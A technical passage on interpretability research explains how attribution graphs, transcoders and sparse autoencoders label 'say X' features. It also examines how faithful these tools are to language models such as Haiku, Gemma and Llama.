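A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive in some of the cases it would be expected to cover because a narrower feature covers them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. A "say during" feature could have a similar gap in text about wars. Neither its promoted tokens nor its strongest examples would reveal the gap, since the examples only show where the feature is active. Anyone who suppressed the feature on a prompt about a war would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with "during".

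Sparse autoencoders also split and absorb features, so neither problem is specific to transcoders.

### What a supernode hides

Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping related features into supernodes by hand. Depending on the claim they want to make about the prompt, they may group features that activate on the same kind of text, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder vectors or the graph's connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

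A supernode can contain features that have little in common on other text. In the graph about Michael Jordan's sport, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers included it because it played the same role on this prompt as the others.

If a researcher groups features because they all promote "during", the label "say during" describes the group accurately but omits the contexts that distinguish its members. Boxes with this label in two different graphs could have no features in common, in which case an intervention on one would be weak evidence about the other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that supernodes make it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different members of a category may be active on different prompts.

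The arrows between supernodes lose information too. An arrow's strength is a weighted average over the features in the receiving group, with more weight on features that get more of their input from outside the group. Suppose a "say during" group has two equally weighted features, and one gets 60% of its input from "war" while the other gets none. The arrow from "war" to "say during" would have a strength of 0.3, even though neither feature gets 30% of its input from "war".

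Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is probably a hierarchical dictionary, in which a general "say during" feature could exist alongside its narrower versions. Matryoshka SAEs, a type of sparse autoencoder, are already designed to do this. The 2025 review lists applying the same idea to cross-layer transcoders as an open question.

### "Sally" because of "Sally"

A label can also be correct but explain very little. Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for the earlier "Sally" have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the output token. The graph traces the output back to the earlier "Sally", which a reader could have guessed from the prompt.

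The "say X" label does not explain why the model copied "Sally" and not another word. Small models solve such prompts with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. "Sally" followed the first "Aunt", so it is a good guess after the second. Researchers had already worked this out for models with only two attention layers and no MLP layers, so Ameisen and colleagues call their own result a kind of regression.

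The same problem came up with a multiple-choice question. Haiku was asked what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it correctly answered B. The graph contains a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", a "say B" feature and a direct path from the "B" in the question. None of these explains how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Looking further, the researchers found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features are crucial.

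The graph omits this because it freezes attention patterns, so its edges show what information the heads carried but not why the heads attended to "Sally" or to option B. Constrained patching also freezes attention patterns, so it cannot show a feature redirecting attention either.

This matters for the labels because a feature can affect the answer without promoting a token. A "correct answer" feature has a clear input description, but its decoder may not promote "B". The feature works partly by making another position attend to the one where it is active. The "end of line" features in the couplets seemed to have a similar role.

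### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this problem by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. A score depends on the residual stream at two positions. The query position is the one that receives information, such as the second "Aunt", and the key position is one that it might attend to, such as "Sally". If x_q and x_k are the streams at these positions, then

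score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

W_QK is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and decoder vector of a feature on the query side, and bⱼ and wⱼ are those of a feature on the key side. The sum runs over all pairs, so 200 active features at each position give 40,000 terms. The researchers sort the terms by size and look at the largest. The softmax function turns a head's scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

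Suppose an "aunt" feature has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt", and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has an activation of 3 at "Sally". If the features' vectors and W_QK give 0.5, this pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. Suppose the head also adds 1 for any name. "Sally" then scores 4, while a "Tom" who isn't an uncle would score 1. If the head could attend only to these two words, "Sally" would receive about 95% of the attention. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, both would score 1 and each receive 50%.

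The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and at each layer in between, information can go through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 16 heads per layer, five layers already allow 17⁵ combinations, or about 1.4 million, before counting the positions a path could visit on the way. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer. Edges then connect only adjacent layers, and each head's contribution to an edge, its head loading, is a single term:

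head loading = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention weight

In this expression, a is an activation, v is a decoder vector, s is the source feature, t is the target feature, and O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix. With this change, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge may be valid only close to the prompt that produced it.

The change also affects what "reading side" means. Kamath and colleagues use the autoencoder's encoder only to find how active each feature is, and they use only decoder vectors to describe how features interact. "Say Sally" features still appear in their graphs, so output labels do not depend on transcoders. But an autoencoder's "say Sally" feature only represents something in the stream. Its encoder, unlike a transcoder feature's, doesn't describe the step that put it there.

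### What the pairs add

For "Aunt Sally", the method found two stages:

1. At the first "Sally", heads copy information from the "Aunt" before it. The scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side. As a result, "Sally" carries the information that it is the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. They find "Sally" and carry it forward, where it activates "say Sally".

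To test the second stage, Kamath and colleagues selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only from the calculation of these heads' attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The intervention didn't change what the heads copied from "Sally", so the feature must have been helping them to find the word.

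The researchers had to change so many heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

A variation with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that a single feature pair is not a complete explanation. When the model continues a second "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" on the query side match features for "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the two sides match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. The head therefore combines at least two separate searches, both of which lead to "Sue".

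On the multiple-choice question, the heads behind the edges to "say B" tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when it calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed these features on the tokens for option B and added them to the tokens for A or C, again only on the key side. They report that the resulting changes in the answer supported this mechanism.

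This doesn't explain how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the rest of the computation.

In another of their examples, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. The graphs trace "Yes" back to a "plausible properties of things" feature and "No" to a "discordant statements" feature. Both receive input from fairly similar features at the word "banana", so these features alone don't explain the difference. The difference lies mainly in which heads carry the information. One set attends to a match between "yellow" and "banana", and another to a mismatch between "red" and "banana". Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to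 "No".

Feature pairs explain a head's attention scores better than they explain its final attention weights. Softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because another position scored low. The method has no automatic way to find the low scores that matter. Kamath and colleagues also left open how position affects where the head attends, for instance when a text mentions two aunts.

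### Attention as part of the graph

The later paper *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a model's attention easier to trace by using additional training to make it sparse. In one graph for a prompt about opposites, five key–query pairs in late layers carry 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small". According to the paper, this agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for opposites.

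The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University keeps the transcoders and adds a second dictionary for attention. Its transcoder features therefore still have separate reading and writing sides, which Kamath and colleagues gave up. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the resulting graphs, which are available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Attention features have their own nodes, and selecting one shows the query and key features that contributed most to where it attends, individually and in pairs. Neuronpedia includes a version of the Dallas graph with these nodes.

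*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) needs no training to find the features that queries and keys match on. Autoencoder features can also specialise in the query or key side of attention, and Liu and Deng measure the two roles separately.

Even so, *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the original approach. It traces circuits in an image generator, taking its attention probabilities from a single run and holding them fixed.

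### Labelling "say X" features automatically

Graphs contain too many features for people to label them all, so researchers often have a language model draft the labels. They usually show the model passages that activate a feature and ask what the passages have in common. This works well for "digital", which is active on similar words, but poorly for "say DAG", which is active on tokens that have little in common. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

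Lin's method for Neuronpedia gives the labelling model both the tokens that follow an activation and the tokens that the feature promotes most. This improved the label for one transcoder feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B. The old method described the feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, but its most promoted tokens are all cities, and the new method labels it "cities".

This feature could well be called "say a city" by the usual definition, since the evidence comes from what it promotes. The "say 8" feature has "say" in its label but does not directly promote "8". So the word "say" in these labels is not a reliable sign that a feature directly promotes anything, and a feature without it may still have an output role. If most of Neuronpedia's "say" labels are in late layers, that is partly because Lin applied the method only to layers 16 to 25.

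Lin gives examples but no accuracy figure. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) evaluates a similar method that also forms supernodes. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, describes each feature using five passages that activate it and lists of the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It then groups the descriptions, starting with those of the 50 most influential features. The model is told to treat "say X" as a stronger claim than "X", to use it only when the evidence is consistent, and never to put the two in the same group.

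The study compared these groups with human-made groups on 15 of the graphs that Hanna and colleagues published for Gemma-2-2B. A language model was given a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, or the five passages out of ten that activate the group's members.

| Groups | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
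| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini formed the automatic groups from written descriptions, and the test of picking features also uses descriptions, so the higher scores on that test do not show that the automatic groups are better. A person may instead group features by their edges. The scores for passages are a fairer comparison, and on those the automatic and manual groups are about equal. But passages only test which text activates a group, so a "say Austin" group could get a perfect score without raising the probability of "Austin".

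Patel and colleagues did test the effects of groups for an intermediate state or country. The method found such a group for 97 of 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. This supports labels such as "Texas", but the test did not cover the "say" labels.

The method also ignores layers, positions and edges, and its labels on arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses some of this missing information by labeling transcoder features partly from their connections to each other.

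Patel and colleagues also instruct the model not to form "say" groups for function words such as "of", "in" and "after", because these rarely help explain an answer. "During" is also a preposition, so the method would probably leave the features that produce it ungrouped on any of Ameisen and colleagues' twelve prompts.

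## Copenhagen and Denmark: how the choice of dictionary moves the boundary

The features that appear between a word and the answer depend on the transcoder as well as the model. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". They made one graph with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and another with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the output of the MLP layer where they read. The per-layer graph has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole path.

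### Why there are seven Copenhagen features

The path probably exists because later layers have to write Copenhagen again to keep it readable. In many models, including the 18-layer one, the residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer. The normalization step divides by that length, so anything an early layer wrote gradually shrinks. If Copenhagen has length 1 in a stream of length 10, it makes up a tenth of the stream, but only a fortieth once the stream has grown to 40. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each rewrite, whereas a single CLT feature can write to all the later layers because it has a separate decoder vector for each.

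The shorter graph is easier to interpret and less fragile. If a per-layer transcoder has no feature for one link in the chain, a researcher can't trace the effect back past the gap.

Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. Path length is the number of edges between a token embedding and the output, and the average is apparently weighted by influence. For example, if half the influence went through two-edge paths and half through three-edge paths, the average would be 2.5.

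It is not quite clear which prompts the two figures cover. The paper describes an average over unpruned graphs from a dataset of ordinary text, but its table links each figure to a single graph of a capital-city analogy. Either way, the figures describe whole graphs, so they do not mean that the CLT shortened the Copenhagen path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

### One reading side, many writing sides

A feature's layer shows both where it reads and where it writes in a per-layer transcoder, but only where it reads in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature that detects "Copenhagen" in layer 1 can write directly to the last layers, where "say X" features are common.

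Suppose such a feature writes Copenhagen to layers 1 to 7 and Denmark to the last layer. It would clearly be an input feature based on the text that activates it, but its last decoder vector would promote "Denmark", as a "say Denmark" feature would. Because it reads from an early layer, it can't respond to anything the model computes later, but what it can promote isn't limited in the same way.

This is a problem for any rule that uses layers to separate the two kinds. Birardi's method, for instance, accepts a feature as Say-X only if it is in layer 7 or later, although the method uses CLTs, whose earlier features can write to the same late layers. But the invented feature is an extreme case. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly through to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

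Having many decoder vectors also complicates steering. The CLT learns to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, including output that reacts to an earlier layer. Suppose layer 2 adds 1 unit of Copenhagen, and layer 3 reacts by adding another 0.5. A CLT feature that reproduces both has a decoder vector of length 1 for layer 2 and one of length 0.5 for layer 3, which add up to 1.5.

Suppose a researcher adds both vectors while the model runs normally. Layer 3 adds 0.5 in response to the extra unit, and the researcher's vector adds another 0.5, so the total is 2 instead of 1.5. Constrained patching avoids this double counting, which can compound over more layers.

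The example also shows a limit of decoder vectors as evidence. The 0.5 correctly describes what layer 3 adds, but not whether layer 3 responded to the original word or to layer 2's output.

### Steps that a CLT can skip

In the per-layer graph, but not in the CLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that the model has no single point where it stops processing the question and starts preparing the answer. The CLT graph makes that boundary look cleaner. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original model also has this loop, the CLT is unfaithful, meaning that it reaches the right values by different steps.

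They hope this risk is smaller because the CLT learns from a wide range of text and has to match the MLP output at every layer instead of only the final output. They don't claim that this guarantees the same mechanism.

Matching every layer is not enough, as Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They built a two-layer model by hand, so they knew its steps. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d:

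- The first layer has four neurons. Two of them compare a with b: one calculates ReLU(a − b − 1), and the other does the same with a and b swapped. The remaining two compare c with d in the same way. For each pair that differs, one neuron equals 1.
- The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both pairs differ, and 0 otherwise.

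The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but the CLT used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final result directly. Cutting the connection between the layers in the original model destroys the answer, so the CLT left out a step that the model uses.

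The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a concatenated length of √2, or about 1.4. Two features that each write one such vector have a total length of 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N and N. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there.

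Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the top token in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. But a faithful CLT would also move features earlier, since it replaces a chain of repeated features with the first one. These results are consistent with missing steps but don't show that any are missing.

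In a more specific case, Gemma-2-2B continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph contains one group of features that promotes "sell" and related words, and another that is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs in general. The verb features were active in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

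In the CLT graph, Lange and colleagues found a "say sell-words" feature but no counterpart to the verb features. The "say" feature got most of its input from features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the licence. The graph therefore included the features closest to the prompt and the output but missed a more general feature between them. A graph with this bias will make the split between input and output features look sharper than it is.

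The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true steps in this case. Gemma may use a lookup table, in which case the per-layer transcoders have added a step that plays no part in the answer. CLTs also keep some middle features, such as "Texas" in the graphs for both Haiku and Gemma. If a middle feature is missing from a CLT graph, that is weak evidence that the model has no such step, while interventions support the "Texas" step.

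Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the √N discount, but they had not tested this. A reader who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 commented that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a one-layer model that calculates absolute values. The model can do this with two neurons for each number x, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the input (1, −2, 3) occurs very often in the training data, a transcoder could use one feature that recognises the whole list and writes (1, 2, 3), instead of three features for the separate numbers. The output would be correct and fewer features would be active, but the feature would not describe how the model calculates absolute values.

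### How far the graphs match the model

In one of their two main tests of faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph in turn, on 20 prompts, and measured the effect on later features. The size of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. This is encouraging, but they used constrained patching over a few layers, which makes agreement on direct effects almost automatic.

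The broader test mentioned in the acronym case compared the effects of the same change in the error-corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The largest CLTs did slightly worse than smaller ones on direction and clearly worse on size. So a larger dictionary can reproduce the model's activations better without responding to a change more like the model does.

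Per-layer transcoders were not clearly better than the CLT. They predicted the direction of an effect about as well and had a lower error one layer later, but the errors of the largest per-layer transcoders then grew slightly faster than the CLT's. The test therefore does not show which graph of the Copenhagen prompt is more accurate.

CLTs do better than per-layer transcoders on the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes. In one comparison, the CLT scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues confirm the advantage in GPT-2, even for dictionaries with about the same number of parameters, although they describe the gap as not dramatic.

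But shorter paths also raise this score, because each step loses some influence to errors. In the same comparison, about 80% of a node's important inputs came from non-error nodes with the CLT, and 78% with the per-layer transcoders. Raising these fractions to the power of the average path lengths gives roughly 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, which are close to the reported scores. The figures may come from different prompts, so the match could be partly luck. Still, the CLT's advantage may come almost entirely from fewer steps, and its score would be just as high if the model really performed some of the steps the CLT leaves out.

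*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that the two types perform very similarly when they replace the MLP layers in an image model, so comparing outputs does not settle the matter either. The review lists as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model.

### Transcoder features that are neurons

If different dictionaries give different graphs, some features may reflect the dictionary more than the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests this by comparing transcoder features with the model's own neurons.

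The models in the study have gated neurons, which read two directions instead of one. If g and u are the inner products of the stream with the neuron's gate vector and its other reading vector, the activation is σ(g)·u, where σ is a function similar to ReLU. The neuron multiplies its output vector by this activation. Since u can be negative, the neuron can either add or subtract its output vector.

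The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. When the activation is strong, each unit responds to approximately one direction. This direction is the sum of the two reading vectors for the positive unit and their difference for the negative unit. A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron.

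The study covers 13 public transcoders. These are some of the results for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
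| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active far more often than other features. The increase with model size in Gemma occurs because the larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stay the same size.

Two further tests suggest that neuron features are more reliable. When the researchers trained transcoders with 32,000 features from two random starting points, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and slightly under half of these were neuron features. If a feature disappears when someone retrains the dictionary, its label may not describe anything stable in the model.

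The other test used the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in an MLP layer's input change its output. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The other features help reproduce the output but capture little of how it depends on the input, which is what a graph is supposed to show. But even 0.3 is low, and the Jacobian only covers small changes.

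The combination of what a neuron feature reads and what it writes comes from the model. Neuron features are rare in early layers and common in late ones, so "say X" features may match neurons more often than word detectors do. The study does not separate these two kinds of features, so this is a guess.

A feature that matches no single neuron can still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. When the "red" feature was also active, a neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from its other uses. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that a transcoder can separate meanings that neurons mix.

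The study also found that, in two CLTs, features that write more to later layers match neurons less well (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). The researchers take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers would also fail to match any single neuron, so the result doesn't distinguish the useful merging in the Copenhagen chain from the skipping in the toy model.

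### What neurons read and write

Neurons make it possible to compare reading and writing without a dictionary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, calculated the cosine similarities between the reading and output vectors of the neurons in 12 models. They use a threshold of 0.5 to sort neurons into six classes:

| Output vector compared with the ungated reading vector | Also aligned with the gate vector | Not aligned with the gate vector |
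|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Enrichment neurons add more of what they detect, and depletion neurons remove it. Only orthogonal output neurons write something unrelated to both directions they read.

Suppose the gate vector of a conditional enrichment neuron detects that a capital city is likely to come next, and its other two vectors represent Austin. Many of these models use Swish as the gate function, which turns a gate value of 2 into about 1.76. At that gate value, the neuron adds 1.76 units of Austin if the stream contains 1 unit, and subtracts 1.76 if the stream contains −1 unit. It adds nothing when the gate value is 0. The same neuron can therefore work as "say Austin" on one prompt and as "don't say Austin" on another, and a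 transcoder would need two features to represent it.

In all 12 models, the median similarity between the ungated reading vector and the output vector was positive in early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons build up information about a concept for factual recall, while depletion neurons refine the prediction. Enrichment would also fit the seven Copenhagen features, which repeatedly write what they read.

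Depletion can make "say X" labels wrong. A late neuron may activate when X is a plausible next token and then lower X's score. X would often follow the text that activates this neuron, so an automatic label based on the following tokens could be "say X", even though the neuron makes X less likely. The mistake can only be found by examining the neuron's output vector or intervening on the neuron.

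These cosines describe each neuron separately. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) instead compares a layer's actual pairing of reading and output vectors with other ways of pairing the same vectors.

Vectors can also be similar without meaning the same thing. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could look like an enrichment neuron, because related concepts can have similar directions. The same would be true of a neuron that reads "Copenhagen" and writes "Denmark", so its cosine similarity alone would not show whether it repeats the word in the prompt or supplies the answer.

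## Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1: measuring both sides of autoencoder features

Comparing each side of a feature with the model's vocabulary gives more information than measuring the angle between the two sides. Liu and Deng made this vocabulary comparison for residual stream sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In Llama, features for input words and features for output words were found at different depths, but the two kinds are hard to tell apart in Gemma, largely because Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens.

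### Two token lists for each feature

Each feature gets two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

reading score = encoder vector · embedding of the token

writing score = normalized decoder vector · unembedding of the token

The reading scores are the de-embedding that Dunefsky and colleagues used for transcoders. The writing scores are the decoder vector's direct effect on the logits, computed after applying the model's final normalization to the vector. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the tokens with the highest writing scores are "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and similar tokens. For another feature, they are words for "your" in several languages.

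Many lists are less clear, so Liu and Deng needed a rule for deciding which ones are coherent. They compared 23 measures and kept three that correlate only moderately with each other:

- Spelling: the average similarity between the ten highest-scoring tokens, based on how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one token into another. Turning "trust" into "distrust" takes three insertions, and the longer word has eight letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/8 ≈ 0.63.
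- Meaning: the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
- Concentration: the entropy of the 100 highest scores after a softmax. It would be 0 if one token had all the weight and ln 100 ≈ 4.605 if all 100 had the same weight.

A feature passes if it is above the first two cut-offs and below the third. Liu and Deng call passing features "semantic", but "token-coherent" is a more exact name. A "say a capital" feature is clearly an output feature, but it would probably fail the spelling test because "Austin" and "Sacramento" share few letters.

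None of the measures has a natural gap between coherent and incoherent features. The researchers therefore chose one layer for each model and side, set each cut-off at that layer's median, and used the same cut-offs in every other layer.

| Side | Model | Layer used | Spelling, at least | Meaning, at least | Entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
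| Writing | Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Writing | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 |
| Reading | Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.149 | 0.282 | 4.6048 |
| Reading | Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0.153 | 0.348 | 4.6050 |
| Reading | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 4.5976 |

The cut-offs are medians, so half the features in the chosen layer pass each test by design. The pass rates can therefore show how layers differ, but not what share of features has a meaning.

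The entropy cut-offs on the reading side are also close to the maximum of 4.605, so a feature can pass with nearly equal weight on all 100 tokens. The formula normalizes the decoder vector but not the encoder vector. Lengthening an encoder vector lowers the entropy without changing the order of the tokens, so the test may partly select for long encoder vectors.

### Depth profiles in the two model families

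| Model | Mean pass rate, writing side | Mean pass rate, reading side | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.01% | 24.66% | Both high at the two ends and low in the middle |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.62% | 25.16% | Both high at the two ends and low in the middle |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | Writing rises from near zero to over 50%; reading starts high and fades |

In Llama, the reading-side rate is negligible after the first third of the model. The two curves cross at about layer 11, where fewer than 1% of features pass either test. Features that fail both may still be meaningful, because by that depth the model may represent a word in a direction that matches neither its embedding nor its unembedding. A middle feature like "Texas" could easily fail both tests for this reason.

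The shapes of the profiles do not depend much on the cut-offs. When Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the writing-side rate for Gemma-2-2B fell from 50.4% to 9.9%, but the layers stayed in nearly the same order. Across the three models, the rank correlation with the original writing-side profile never fell below 0.95. The reading-side profiles were less stable, with a minimum correlation of 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B.

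The researchers also showed the top five tokens of many features to a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asked whether the tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed well with the rule, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, the test was easy because it included only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three.

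### One matrix or two

Gemma has tied embeddings, meaning it uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token. Llama 3.1 uses a separate matrix for each.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured how different the two matrices can be in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, a small open model, a token's embedding and unembedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.012, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. Fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the similarity to only 0.574.

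A made-up example with two directions shows how this could produce the results for Gemma and Llama. Suppose the embedding of "Dallas" is (1, 0), and its unembedding is (1, 0) in a tied model and (0, 1) in an untied one. Each model has an early SAE feature that detects the word and a late one that predicts it, and each feature has the same vector on its input and output sides.

| Model | Feature | Encoder and decoder | Reading score for "Dallas" | Writing score for "Dallas" |
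|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | "Dallas" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tied | "say Dallas" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Untied | "Dallas" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Untied | "say Dallas" | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

In the tied model, both scores are high early and late in the network, as in Gemma. In the untied model, the reading score is high early and the writing score is high late, as in Llama. No feature in either model reads one thing and writes another. Llama's pattern is therefore good evidence that different features handle input and output words, but not that the two sides of a single feature differ in meaning.

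Tied embeddings also make "say" labels less reliable. An early Gemma feature that only detects "Dallas" will seem to promote "Dallas", because the word's input direction is also its output direction. A transcoder feature that strengthens that direction will seem to promote the word too. Much of the open work on attribution graphs uses Gemma-2-2B, where the list of tokens an early-layer feature promotes is weak evidence that the model is about to output any of them.

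The opposite mistake is possible in an untied model. An early word detector in Llama could write exactly what it reads and still fail Arad and colleagues' test for input features, because the tokens it promotes need not match the tokens that activate it.

The shared matrix does not serve both jobs equally well. Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied matrix of another OLMo-1B model with the untied model's input and output matrices, again after fitting linear maps. The average similarity was 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. They attribute this to early training, when the output layer's gradients are much larger than the input layer's. If Gemma is similar, even its reading-side lists come from a matrix shaped mainly for prediction.

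Qwen-3 models up to 4B have tied embeddings, while those from 8B up have untied ones. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of planning across five model sizes includes both kinds, so their smaller and larger models differ in embedding tying as well as size.

### How closely an encoder matches its decoder

Even with tying, one matrix can give two different lists if a feature's encoder and decoder point in different directions. Liu and Deng therefore measured the cosine similarity between the two sides of each feature. The average for Gemma-2-9B is about 0.8 in most layers and drops to about 0.55 in the early ones. For Llama, it is substantially lower at every depth.

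Both figures for Gemma are high, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. Llama differs from Gemma in having two matrices instead of one, and in having less similar vectors. Either difference could help explain why Llama's two profiles are separate. Scoring Llama's decoder vectors against the embedding matrix would help distinguish these explanations. If the early features also passed that test, both of their sides would be about input words, and the difference in matrices would be enough to explain why the usual writing-side test doesn't detect them.

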